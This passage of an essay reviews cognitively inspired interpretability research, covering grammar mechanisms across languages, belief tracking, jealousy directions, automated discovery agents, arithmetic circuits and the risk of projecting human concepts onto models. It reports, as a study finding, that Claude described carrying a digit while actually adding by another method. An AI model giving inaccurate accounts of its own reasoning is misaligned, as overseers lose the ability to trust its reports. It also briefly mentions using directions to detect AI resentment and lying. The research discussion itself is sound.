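Human readers also use meaning to work out a sentence's grammar, and models seem to do the same. *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks* (Leshinskaya and Webb) summarises work by Idan Blank on attention heads that specialise in one grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. These heads were the best candidates for processing grammar independently of meaning, but they were still influenced by how plausible a sentence was.

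### Do different languages share a grammatical mechanism?

Linguists have long suspected that people use the same mental mechanisms to process similar structures in different languages, but they cannot test this by swapping parts of a speaker's brain. In August 2026, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* tested the idea in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

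The researchers used DAS to find a direction that controls one grammatical choice in one language, such as whether "is" or "are" follows "The man near the cabinet" or "The men near the cabinet". They then swapped values along the same direction in another language. In Italian, for example, the swap should change "è" to "sono". They did this for three constructions across 15 languages, although not every language has all three.

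The directions worked much better across languages than on unrelated constructions or ungrammatical endings. A direction might only link translations of the same words, so another test used other words in place of "is" and "are". The swaps still worked for the two constructions that allowed other words.

Directions transferred better between languages with more similar grammars, at all nine combinations of construction and position in the sentence. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. The researchers had also expected smaller models to share more across languages, because they have less room for separate mechanisms, but found no clear effect of size. Earlier studies had found shared grammatical features without this theory, so its main contribution was to predict which languages would share most.

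### Belief: how a model finds what a character knows

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand that someone can believe something untrue. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands Sally's belief says Sally will look in the basket. The invented story about Mara's key has the same form.

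*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler stories to test two Llama models and a Qwen model. In one, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The containers are opaque, so neither character knows what is in the other's unless the story says that one can see what the other does. The model must say what a character believes is in a container.

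The researchers proposed that the models use a "lookback". In a lookback, the model stores one copy of a label beside some information and carries another copy forward. When it needs the information, attention matches the two copies and retrieves it, much as a cloakroom attendant uses the number on a ticket to find a coat.

Here the labels record order, such as first or second character, container or drink. The model answers a question in two steps:

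1. It uses the labels for the character and container to find the label of the right drink.
2. It uses the drink's label to find the word itself.

This makes an unusual prediction. In the coffee story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the tea story, the characters appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. Researchers can insert the activation at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story. If that activation contains the word "tea", the answer should become "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the answer should become "beer", the first drink in the coffee story but the right answer to neither question.

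In Llama-3-70B, inserting the activation between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced the answer "beer". Inserting it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model apparently has only the label at first and retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56, as it is hard to think of another simple explanation for the "beer" answers.

When a story states that one character can see the other, the model seems to use another lookback. Prakash and colleagues swapped activations to change "cannot observe" to "can observe", which should turn the answer from "unknown" into a drink. Swapping at the sentence about visibility worked from layers 10 to 23, and swapping at the question worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither swap worked alone, but the two together did. We would expect this if each place holds one copy of a label and the copies have to match.

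The evidence for lookbacks is strong, but we can learn less from it about false beliefs. In these stories, someone fills each container only once, so a character either knows what it holds or doesn't, and none has a false belief like Sally's. To answer "coffee", a model only has to connect Carla, her container and its contents, and it could answer a question about facts in the same way. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM, a separate set of stories about belief.

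The task came from the psychology of belief, but the idea for the mechanism came from earlier research on how models connect things with their properties, including work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt. For example, when a model reads "Laura is a physicist. Greg is a nurse", it gives Laura and "physicist" matching labels. Researchers continuing this work would probably have found lookbacks without a theory of belief.

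### Emotion: the ingredients of jealousy

According to appraisal theory, emotions depend on how people judge a situation. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, applied this to jealousy of another person's success. They took from psychological research the two judgements that should matter most. Superiority, or whether the other person did better, should trigger jealousy. Relevance, or whether success in that area is part of how the jealous person sees themselves, should make it stronger.

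They looked for both judgements in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For superiority, they used 200 pairs of short texts in which the narrator fails and another person either succeeds or fails too. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key, and the next singer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. They took the average difference in activations between the two versions as the direction for superiority. They found directions for relevance and jealousy in the same way, and one for the day of the week as a placebo, since it should make no difference whether a text mentions Tuesday or Thursday.

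In new stories that combined these elements, superiority and relevance both predicted how active the jealousy direction was in the middle and late layers. The day of the week, which served as a placebo, had almost no effect. The researchers then added the direction for superiority or relevance on stories that the models had rated low for jealousy, which raised the ratings, and subtracted it on stories rated high, which lowered them. Adding or subtracting the placebo direction did little.

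The interventions changed how jealous a model judged a person in a story to be. Shou and Guan suggest that developers could use the directions to detect whether an AI system secretly resents its users, but they did not test any such behaviour.

Some of the change may have little to do with jealousy. To extract the superiority direction, Shou and Guan asked each model whether the other person's advantage was "High" or "Low" and recorded the activation just before the answer. The direction may therefore partly represent "High", which could raise any rating. They removed the overlap between their directions, but that would remove only part of a shared "High" component. The placebo would rule this out only if its question also had "High" and "Low" as answers. A simple check would be to steer the models while they rate something unrelated, such as the difficulty of a recipe.

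The analysis also misses the theory's most specific prediction, which is that relevance matters only when the other person has done better. Shou and Guan built this into the ratings they treated as correct:

| | Area matters to the person | Area does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Other person did better | 5 | 2 |
| Other person did not do better | 1 | 1 |

Relevance adds 3 points in the top row and nothing in the bottom row, but the researchers' statistical model adds the two influences together, so it gives relevance the same effect in both rows. With equal numbers of each kind of story, an additive model would still account for 79% of the variation in these ratings. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a language model combines the two judgements as people do. The researchers could test this with their existing stories by checking whether relevance has a larger effect when the other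 person succeeds.

### Which theories earned their place?

A prediction is risky if it would probably have failed had the theory been wrong. By that standard, the cases differ a great deal.

| Case | How risky was the prediction? | Would researchers have found the mechanism anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Low: their behaviour was already known | They already had |
| Order in a novel | High: shuffling could have ruined accuracy | Possibly, since models need some record of position |
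| Abandoned readings | High: two theories predicted opposite effects | Probably not soon |
| Grammar across languages | Moderate: similar languages might not have shared more | In part |
| Belief | High, but it came from research on how models store facts | Probably |
| Jealousy | Low: the test could not detect the key interaction | Probably not in this form |

The theories were most useful when researchers had two that conflicted. Both Ding and Pink et al. would have learned something whichever way their experiments turned out. A single theory is easier to confirm by accident, because researchers tend to measure what it includes and may not notice what it leaves out.

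Theories of human cognition also gave little guidance about where to look inside the model. Ding could predict that the abandoned reading might survive at "the deer" because a transformer cannot revise its earlier activations. Prakash and colleagues could predict "beer" as a location because they had a detailed idea of how attention retrieves information. Both studies took the contrast between inputs from psychology but relied on knowledge of transformers to decide where to look.

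The jealousy study depended most on its theory, since superiority and relevance are not obvious things to look for in a network. But Shou and Guan searched only for the factors the theory named, plus a placebo, and did not check whether a search without the theory would have found the same two.

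## Does this approach find what automated discovery misses?

Theories have led researchers to some mechanisms, but other methods might have found the same ones. The stronger claim is that, for equal effort, a search guided by a cognitive hypothesis finds mechanisms that an unguided search does not. This would be false if automated methods, with the same computing time and working hours, found everything the guided search found. The effort of the guided search includes the time researchers spend on wrong hypotheses.

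An unguided search can miss a mechanism either because it never produces a matching feature or circuit, or because it produces one that nobody notices among thousands of others.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether this approach finds mechanisms that automated discovery misses. Some benchmarks test a related but different question, and cognitive science contributed little to two of the best-documented discoveries.

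### How automated discovery works now

Much automated discovery starts with an SAE. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* describes a typical case. Researchers ran 1.7 million sentences through a small model and kept the 16 passages that most strongly activated each of 36,864 features. GPT-5-mini then read the passages and wrote a short description of each feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* how researchers check such descriptions. A language model marks which texts fit the description, and the description's score depends on how well those marks agree with the feature's activity.

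Circuit search looks for the parts of a model that matter for one task. The researcher supplies pairs of inputs with different right answers. For each connection between components, the method replaces the signal from one input with the signal from the other and measures how much the model's answer changes. Large models have too many connections to test one by one, so most methods estimate these effects from gradients, which show how the answer would respond to small changes anywhere in the model.

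Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers when only the parts in brackets work normally and the rest take their values from the other input. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the whole model's preference. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and calculated its overall distance from 1, so the best score is 0. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the best all-round method scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in four models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. Circuit search therefore works well on this task, but it shows how the parts are connected without showing what each one represents.

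AI agents can do more of the interpretation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) describes an agent that tests and revises feature labels. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it, for up to four rounds. The revised label beat the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

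These figures are less impressive than they look, because up to four revised labels competed against one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would win 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to 80%, and GPT-4o mini's original labels won more often than expected by chance.

The same system can also search for features, but only if someone first sorts example texts into groups, such as Spanish and non-Spanish. In a model with unusually few connections, it recovered neurons that other researchers had found by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

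*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) automates more of the research, using four agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and revise. The agents can search 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and 43 million papers from 26 fields, including psychology, and they have code for 32 methods of analysis. In a test, Mechanist received the main claims of 16 published studies and had to design experiments to check them without seeing the papers. Three human experts rated its work about 9 to 13 percentage points more reliable than that of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent.

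### Where an automated search can go wrong

An SAE can find only the kinds of structure that its design allows. It describes activations as sums of directions, and a standard SAE treats neighbouring tokens as independent. If a model stores a quantity along a curve, an SAE breaks the curve into separate features, and someone then has to notice that those features belong together.

What automated methods find also depends on the choice of text. A feature that helps a model track false beliefs may rarely be active on ordinary web pages, in which case an SAE trained on those pages is unlikely to include it in its dictionary. In circuit search, the pairs of inputs largely define the task. If a researcher swaps the two names in the sentence about Mary and John, the comparison shows how the model chooses between them, but replacing one with a random name shows how the model prefers Mary to someone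 the sentence never mentioned.

Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can also miss the main thing it responds to. One of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's features was first labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting. After testing it, the agent concluded that the feature responded to informal French, which the first label hadn't mentioned.

A cognitive hypothesis could help researchers choose text and label features, because it suggests which inputs to compare and what should differ between them. It is less likely to help them determine what form a feature takes, since few psychological theories describe how a network would store anything.

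### What if researchers already know the target?

Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for locating a variable that the researchers had named in advance, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DAS builds new directions to fit the variable, while the other methods choose from existing parts, either SAE features or single numbers in the activation. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in Llama 3.1 8B, as a percentage averaged over layers. The last column gives the result of swapping the whole activation.

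| Variable | DAS | Single numbers | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right answer, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| A city's language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| The carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS did best on every variable, and SAE features did worse than the raw numbers they should improve on. All the methods used the target variable, including the SAE method, where Mueller and colleagues used it to select features, so the comparison doesn't test guided search against unguided search. The results show that directions built for a known variable work better than features an SAE learned without it, but not that a researcher who had never thought of the variable would have missed it.

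Most of the targets came from working out what each task requires or from earlier research on models, not from cognitive science. The carried digit, which children learn at school, is the closest to a human strategy, and it was the hardest to find. Every method performed at about chance in Gemma 2, and Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't detect. Researchers later found that Llama can add almost perfectly without the dimensions that seemed to encode the carried digit, which fits the first explanation.

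Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They cite a study of 113 detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. In AxBench, a test with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat an SAE at detecting a concept. Asking the model to include a concept also worked better than strengthening an SAE feature. Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by noting that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. They also mention newer studies in which SAEs did better on known concepts.

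A researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline has no single concept to train a classifier on, but an SAE can supply a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues call the relevant concept "unknown" when the researcher can't name it beforehand, even if it is a familiar one such as surprise.

If they are right, a researcher with a hypothesis about sentence ends should test it with a probe or DAS, and one without a hypothesis should start with an SAE. This is sensible advice about which tool to use, but it leaves open whether cognitive science supplies better candidates than an SAE's dictionary.

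### Adding on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. This is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again at 113. It learned to do so with trigonometry:

1. It turns each number into several angles and stores their sines and cosines. For the number a, the angles are 2πka/113, with a different whole number k for each.
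2. It combines the angles for a and b with identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. It scores every possible answer c by how closely its angles match those for a + b.

The score is approximately

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single angle would barely separate neighbouring answers. With k = 1, for example, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. With all five, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

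When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed the others instead. They found the network's method by noticing repeating waves in its weights and activations, not by starting from a theory of human arithmetic. A search for a carried digit would have failed.

Still, people made this discovery through open-ended search, not automation. They were studying a tiny network, and they knew the mathematics of waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much such knowledge matters. Earlier researchers had studied networks that had learned modular multiplication and found every frequency in use and no clear method, but they had described the networks in terms that suit addition.

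When the limit is a prime number, every number except zero is a power of the same base number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a limit of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. In terms of these exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies and turns multiplication into addition. This description, which comes from number theory, reveals the mechanism that the earlier, unsuitable description had hidden.

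*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in a network that generates images, so the method is not specific to text. But networks do not always learn it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task.

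### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents have lines of a fixed width, so a model predicting their text has to predict where each line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. In one prompt, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Claude should start a new line.

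The researchers began by guessing which quantities Claude tracks, then trained probes and swapped activations to find them. They write that this "turned out poorly". They had not distinguished the width of the lines from the count so far, they did not expect Claude to store the width only at line breaks, and they assumed in their first probes that counts lie along a straight line. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers had already found neurons that track line length in older networks about a decade earlier, by inspecting neurons one at a time.

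Gurnee and colleagues started with a dictionary of 10 million features learned without labels. Ten of these features were active at different points in a line, such as one from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. When the researchers read each feature's strongest examples, they could see that dozens of features had something to do with line breaks, but not how they differed. The differences became clear only when they rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured how each feature responded.

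The ten features are pieces of a single curve that winds through six dimensions of the activations. Certain attention heads rotate this curve to line up with a similar curve for line width, offset by a few characters, so they attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. The researchers could change whether Claude started a new line by changing the count within those six dimensions.

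A probe that assumes Claude stores the count along a straight line can still predict it with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Someone who relied only on that result would have found the right variable but misunderstood how Claude stores it. A search of the J-space would have missed the count because it does not appear there.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place. They compare the features that detect the end of a line to boundary cells, which respond at a certain distance from a wall. The comparisons are apt because the cells also come in families with overlapping ranges. But by their own account, the researchers found the mechanism through the unlabelled features and used the comparisons to describe it. Nobody started from place cells, but someone who had might have formed a good hypothesis, that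 Claude represents counts by overlapping ranges, and avoided the straight-line probes.

Human perception did inspire a later test. Arrowheads at the ends of a line can make people misjudge its length, so the researchers looked for text that would similarly mislead Claude's counting. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to code, drew some of the counting heads away from the previous line break and stopped Claude from predicting the new line. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect.

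### Can a search be unguided if the agent knows psychology?

Psychology can guide Mechanist's discoveries. One of its studies examined how models separate facts from beliefs. Suppose a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final took place in New Jersey, and a prompt says that James believes it was in Los Angeles. The model should still answer New Jersey when asked where the final took place, and Los Angeles when asked where James thinks it was. Wang and colleagues say that research on human belief and theory of mind motivated this distinction.

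Mechanist found that questions about other people's beliefs and questions about facts depend on different attention heads in Pythia-1B. Setting one early head to zero reduced accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%. Setting a group of later heads to zero reduced accuracy on fact questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%. Removing random heads made little difference.

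These heads may have nothing to do with belief. The right answer about James is in the prompt, while the right answer about the final must come from what the model learned in training. A head that copies from the prompt and other heads that recall facts would produce the same results. Researchers could check this with prompts that mention Los Angeles without saying that anyone believes anything.

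A hypothesis from theory of mind is a cognitive hypothesis whether a person or an agent proposes it, so the distinction between guided and unguided search still applies to agents like Mechanist. Agents could even make this distinction easier to study, because researchers can control what an agent reads. Wang and colleagues partly did this by removing the agent's database of scientific knowledge. Its hypotheses became less varied, and asking for more of them stopped adding variety sooner.

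But varied hypotheses are not necessarily correct, and the researchers did not count how many confirmed mechanisms the agent found with and without the database. The database also contained research on AI mechanisms, so we can't tell how much the psychology contributed. And the language model behind the agent had presumably learned a good deal of psychology in training, so the agent could still draw on that knowledge without the database.

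Some researchers want to rely less on explicit hypotheses. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, calls this a "bitter lesson" approach, in which researchers scale up learned systems and let them discover what matters. One such system, trained on about 100 million tokens of web text, reduces a model's activations to 16 active concepts and uses only those to predict the model's behaviour. Barez prefers explicit hypotheses and interventions, because a system trained to predict accurately may give explanations that sound right but don't help experts catch mistakes. Researchers using such a system still have to decide what to ask about a model, and cognitive science could help them choose.

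### An experiment that would settle the claim

A fair test would give the same AI agent the same models, tools and budget several times, changing only the hypotheses it receives:

| Condition | What the agent receives | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Findings about how people produce each behaviour | To test the claim |
| Mismatched | The same findings, assigned to the wrong behaviours | Any specific idea might help |
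| Engineering | Equally detailed ideas from computer science and mathematics | A good idea from any field might help |
| Unguided | SAE features and circuits, with no hypotheses | To see what the cognitive condition adds |
| Unguided, repeated | The same again | To measure the role of luck |

A separate group should choose the behaviours before the search begins. It should pick some that psychologists have studied closely and some they have not. Otherwise, the choice of behaviours could decide the result.

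The models and behaviours should also be new. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares agents' explanations with those of human researchers on six published circuit analyses, and warns that a match may reflect memorisation. Researchers could build mechanisms into some of the models, as Mueller and colleagues did for the Mary and John task, so that the right answer is known. The agent's knowledge of psychology is harder to deal with. The cleanest solution would be to build the agent on a language model trained without psychology texts, although ordinary writing about people would still contain some psychology.

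Judges who don't know which condition produced a result should count only mechanisms that pass intervention tests on new inputs. They should also record how many proposed mechanisms fail, since an agent with a persuasive theory may report more false ones.

The claim is about what an unguided search misses, so the test needs to compare which behaviours each search explains, not just how many. Suppose there are 40 behaviours, and the cognitive and unguided searches each explain 20, with 12 in common. Each has then found 8 mechanisms that the other missed. But search agents' results can vary a lot from run to run, so if two unguided runs also have only 12 in common, the difference may be luck.

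If the cognitive condition beats the unguided one but only equals the engineering one, the benefit comes from having a good hypothesis, not from psychology in particular. The researchers should also let the unguided search continue past its budget. If it finds the missing mechanisms with twice the effort, cognitive hypotheses save time but only lead to mechanisms that automated discovery could also find.

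## How can human concepts mislead the search?

A finding about people can help researchers find a mechanism, but it can also make them think they have found one when they haven't. Projection means reading a human concept into a model's internals when the evidence does not support it. Researchers can check for most forms of projection, and many of these checks take little more effort than the original experiment.

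### Information that is present but unused

Someone who wants to write 200 in base 16 can follow a recipe. Dividing 200 by 16 gives 12.5, so the first digit is 12, and the remainder, 8, is the second. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to give one such digit from the number N, the base B and the digit's position D, counting from zero on the right. As a formula, the recipe is

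digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means dropping the fraction and mod B means taking the remainder after dividing by B. Three networks with different random starting points averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

The researchers then looked for the recipe's intermediate steps. The position comes last in the prompt, so the activation at its token can combine all three ingredients. Linear probes recovered Bᴰ from this activation with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with 0.96. The final digit became readable late in the network, at the tokens where the network produces the answer. These results are consistent with the recipe but don't establish that the networks follow it.

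One warning was that untrained copies of the networks also contained the intermediate quantities, in some cases almost as clearly. An intervention provided stronger evidence. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output tokens read from the position token with the equivalent from a second prompt. If the output tokens read the quotient there, changing the number, the base or the position should change the answer.

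| What differed in the second prompt | Kept the original answer | Gave the second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100% | 0% |
| Base | 100% | 0% |
| Position | 0% | 99.84% |

The output tokens use only the position from that token, even though the quotient is there too. A circuit search supported this, showing that the three ingredients travel mostly separately and meet at the output. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the output, so the networks may still do something like the recipe there. They suggest that the quotient could be a by-product. All token positions share the same feed-forward weights, so a calculation that is useful at the output may also leave traces at positions where its result isn't used.

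To check, researchers can intervene on one ingredient at a time. Darade and Thorat still defend probes, because the probes gave them a hypothesis precise enough to test. Their networks were small and learned only one task, so we can't tell from these results how often probes mislead researchers studying large language models.

### The right answer by another method

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead adds these numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

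When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by having its weights adjusted until the answers came out right. Its explanation therefore need not match the method it uses.

Claude's mistakes might not have revealed the difference either. A child who forgets to carry gets 85. A model that estimated 88 instead of 92 would also get 85, because that is the number ending in 5 closest to 88.

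*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Saying that a model adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. Because different methods can produce the same outputs, researchers who want to tell two methods apart need to find a step where the methods differ and intervene there.

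Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might work out "six months after August" by moving six steps around the circle. Or it might turn August into 8, add 6, and turn 14 into February. The two methods differ when a question goes past the end of the year. One month after August and thirteen months after August are the same place on the circle, but the sums are 9 and 21.

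The researchers took part of the activation from a months question at layer 18 and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, Llama gave the sum from the months question, such as 14 for six months after August, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month, and it distinguished 9 from 21, though both correspond to September. In the reverse swap, an activation from "6 + 8 =" made Llama answer "February" to a different months question, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. A circular representation of the answer month became detectable only from about layer 22, after Llama had done the addition.

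The addition itself is less familiar. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Feucht and colleagues explain that Llama works out several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds that the sum is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4. Together with remainders from dividing by larger numbers, these single out 14. The researchers traced this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. But to control Llama's answers, they had to make the remainder signals ten times stronger than normal, so the account is probably incomplete.

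Asking a model how it did something can be of some use. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted representations of known concepts into models' activations and found that the models could sometimes notice and correctly name them. People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable too. Dehaene and Naccache point to experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain choices they did not make. A model's description of its own method, like a person's, is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

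### Labels that claim more than the test

Suppose adding a direction to a model's activations makes it rate characters in stories as more jealous. Calling this "the jealousy direction" is convenient but can mislead, because jealousy in people is also a feeling and affects how they treat others. The ratings don't test for either. Shou and Guan's proposal for detecting resentment in AI systems also relies only on ratings.

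The labels went beyond the evidence even for the characters. On Shou and Guan's five-point scale, 3 means feeling inadequate, 4 means resenting an unfair result, and 5 means wishing for the other person's downfall. A fixed rule assigned a 5 to every story in which someone else succeeds at something the character cares about. In one story, a baseball player dreams of becoming the team's best pitcher but stays on the bench while a teammate gets the role. The player might well feel inadequate or unfairly treated, but the rule still assigns a 5. No story could receive a 3 or a 4, so a model's agreement with these labels can't show that it distinguishes hostility from disappointment.

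Shou and Guan also left out two influences they found in the psychological literature: how similar the two people are, and whether the character is doing well in some other part of life. They considered these secondary, which is reasonable for a first study, but leaving them out makes their "jealousy" narrower than the psychologists' version.

Researchers can check a conclusion by replacing the label with a description of what was measured and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. For example, they can replace "envy direction" with "a direction that raises ratings of envy in short stories." The claim that researchers can change this direction is well supported, but more evidence is needed to show that it can reveal whether an AI system resents its users.

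*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a model and for what the pattern represents. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it represents the content. Using one word for both can make them easy to confuse. A jealousy feature is a vehicle with jealousy as its content, and a model can have one without being jealous, just as a novelist can describe a jealous husband without being jealous.

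The distinction also separates the question of which properties a model represents from the question of what form each representation takes. Shou and Guan's experiments are relevant to both, but neither answer would show that the model has emotions.

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers throughout, rather than consult them after they have results. Deception is one of their main examples. Before researchers look for signs that a model is lying, they have to decide what lying requires and whether models have the beliefs and intentions it involves. Philosophy can help researchers design an experiment that is relevant to their claim, though it can't settle what a particular direction does.

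Researchers can also defend a human label by defining it narrowly. To Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something means that it has entered the global workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". Researchers who use that definition can apply the theory to a machine without claiming anything more about feelings. The definition is clear, but many readers will have a different one in mind, and the dispute over Claude's "workspace" was partly about which features of the human theory the word implies.

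### Concepts that people don't have

Researchers who search only for human concepts also risk overlooking everything else. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They conclude that researchers will need new words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that researchers want machines to learn.

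Researchers had already found counterparts of human ideas, such as the safety of the king, inside chess programs. Schut and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, for ideas that the best human players did not already have. Four grandmasters, all winners of world titles, were able to learn some of the ideas they found.

A new word can also protect researchers from their own expectations. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron, which became known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the property sentiment_M, with M for machine. The unfamiliar name reminds researchers that the property probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover.

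They also showed how to give a model a new word. They add the word to the model's vocabulary and use examples of better and worse responses to learn the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the model's weights unchanged. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts. One of their words controls the length of a response, another produces more varied responses, and a third stands for what the model treats as a good response. Only the third starts from one of the model's own concepts, since the first two teach it human ones. The demonstration therefore gives less support for creating words for a model's own concepts, which is the part of the proposal that matters most here.

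Existing words might be enough if researchers are willing to write long descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues agree but argue that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. Without the word "house", people could still describe a house each time they mentioned one, but they would find it much harder to come up with "houseboat".

The clearest examples in language models, though, can be described with existing words. Mathematicians already had names for the remainders that Llama uses to add and for the curve on which Claude counts the characters in a line. Researchers needed the idea of looking for these structures more than they needed new words. AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself, while language models learn from human writing, so AlphaZero was less likely to develop human concepts. The chess study shows that a machine can learn useful concepts that people lack, but not how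 common such concepts are in language models.

Researchers can check for missing concepts by measuring how much of a model's behaviour the human concept leaves unexplained. For example, they can remove the parts of the model that the concept doesn't account for. If performance falls sharply, the model also relies on something else, and an unguided method such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may help find it.

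Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful that people can understand what such a search finds. They conjecture that when a network learns an algorithm that works on new inputs, people can understand that algorithm. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. The principle is compatible with the case for new words, because people can come to understand ideas they have never had before. The four grandmasters are an encouraging example, although they were among the people best placed to learn.

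### Patterns in noise

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal was significantly related to the task. A scan covers thousands of places, so if researchers test each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will pass by chance.

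A search for a human concept in a language model can turn up many false matches. Suppose a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation contained nothing related to jealousy. A test with a 5% error rate would still pick out about 6,500 of the 131,000 numbers at a single token by chance. A researcher who expected to find jealousy could then choose the most convincing ones as evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from AI research. Probes, SAEs and circuit searches have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as did the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues tested. Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the false positives in the salmon study, but it does not fix the harder cases.

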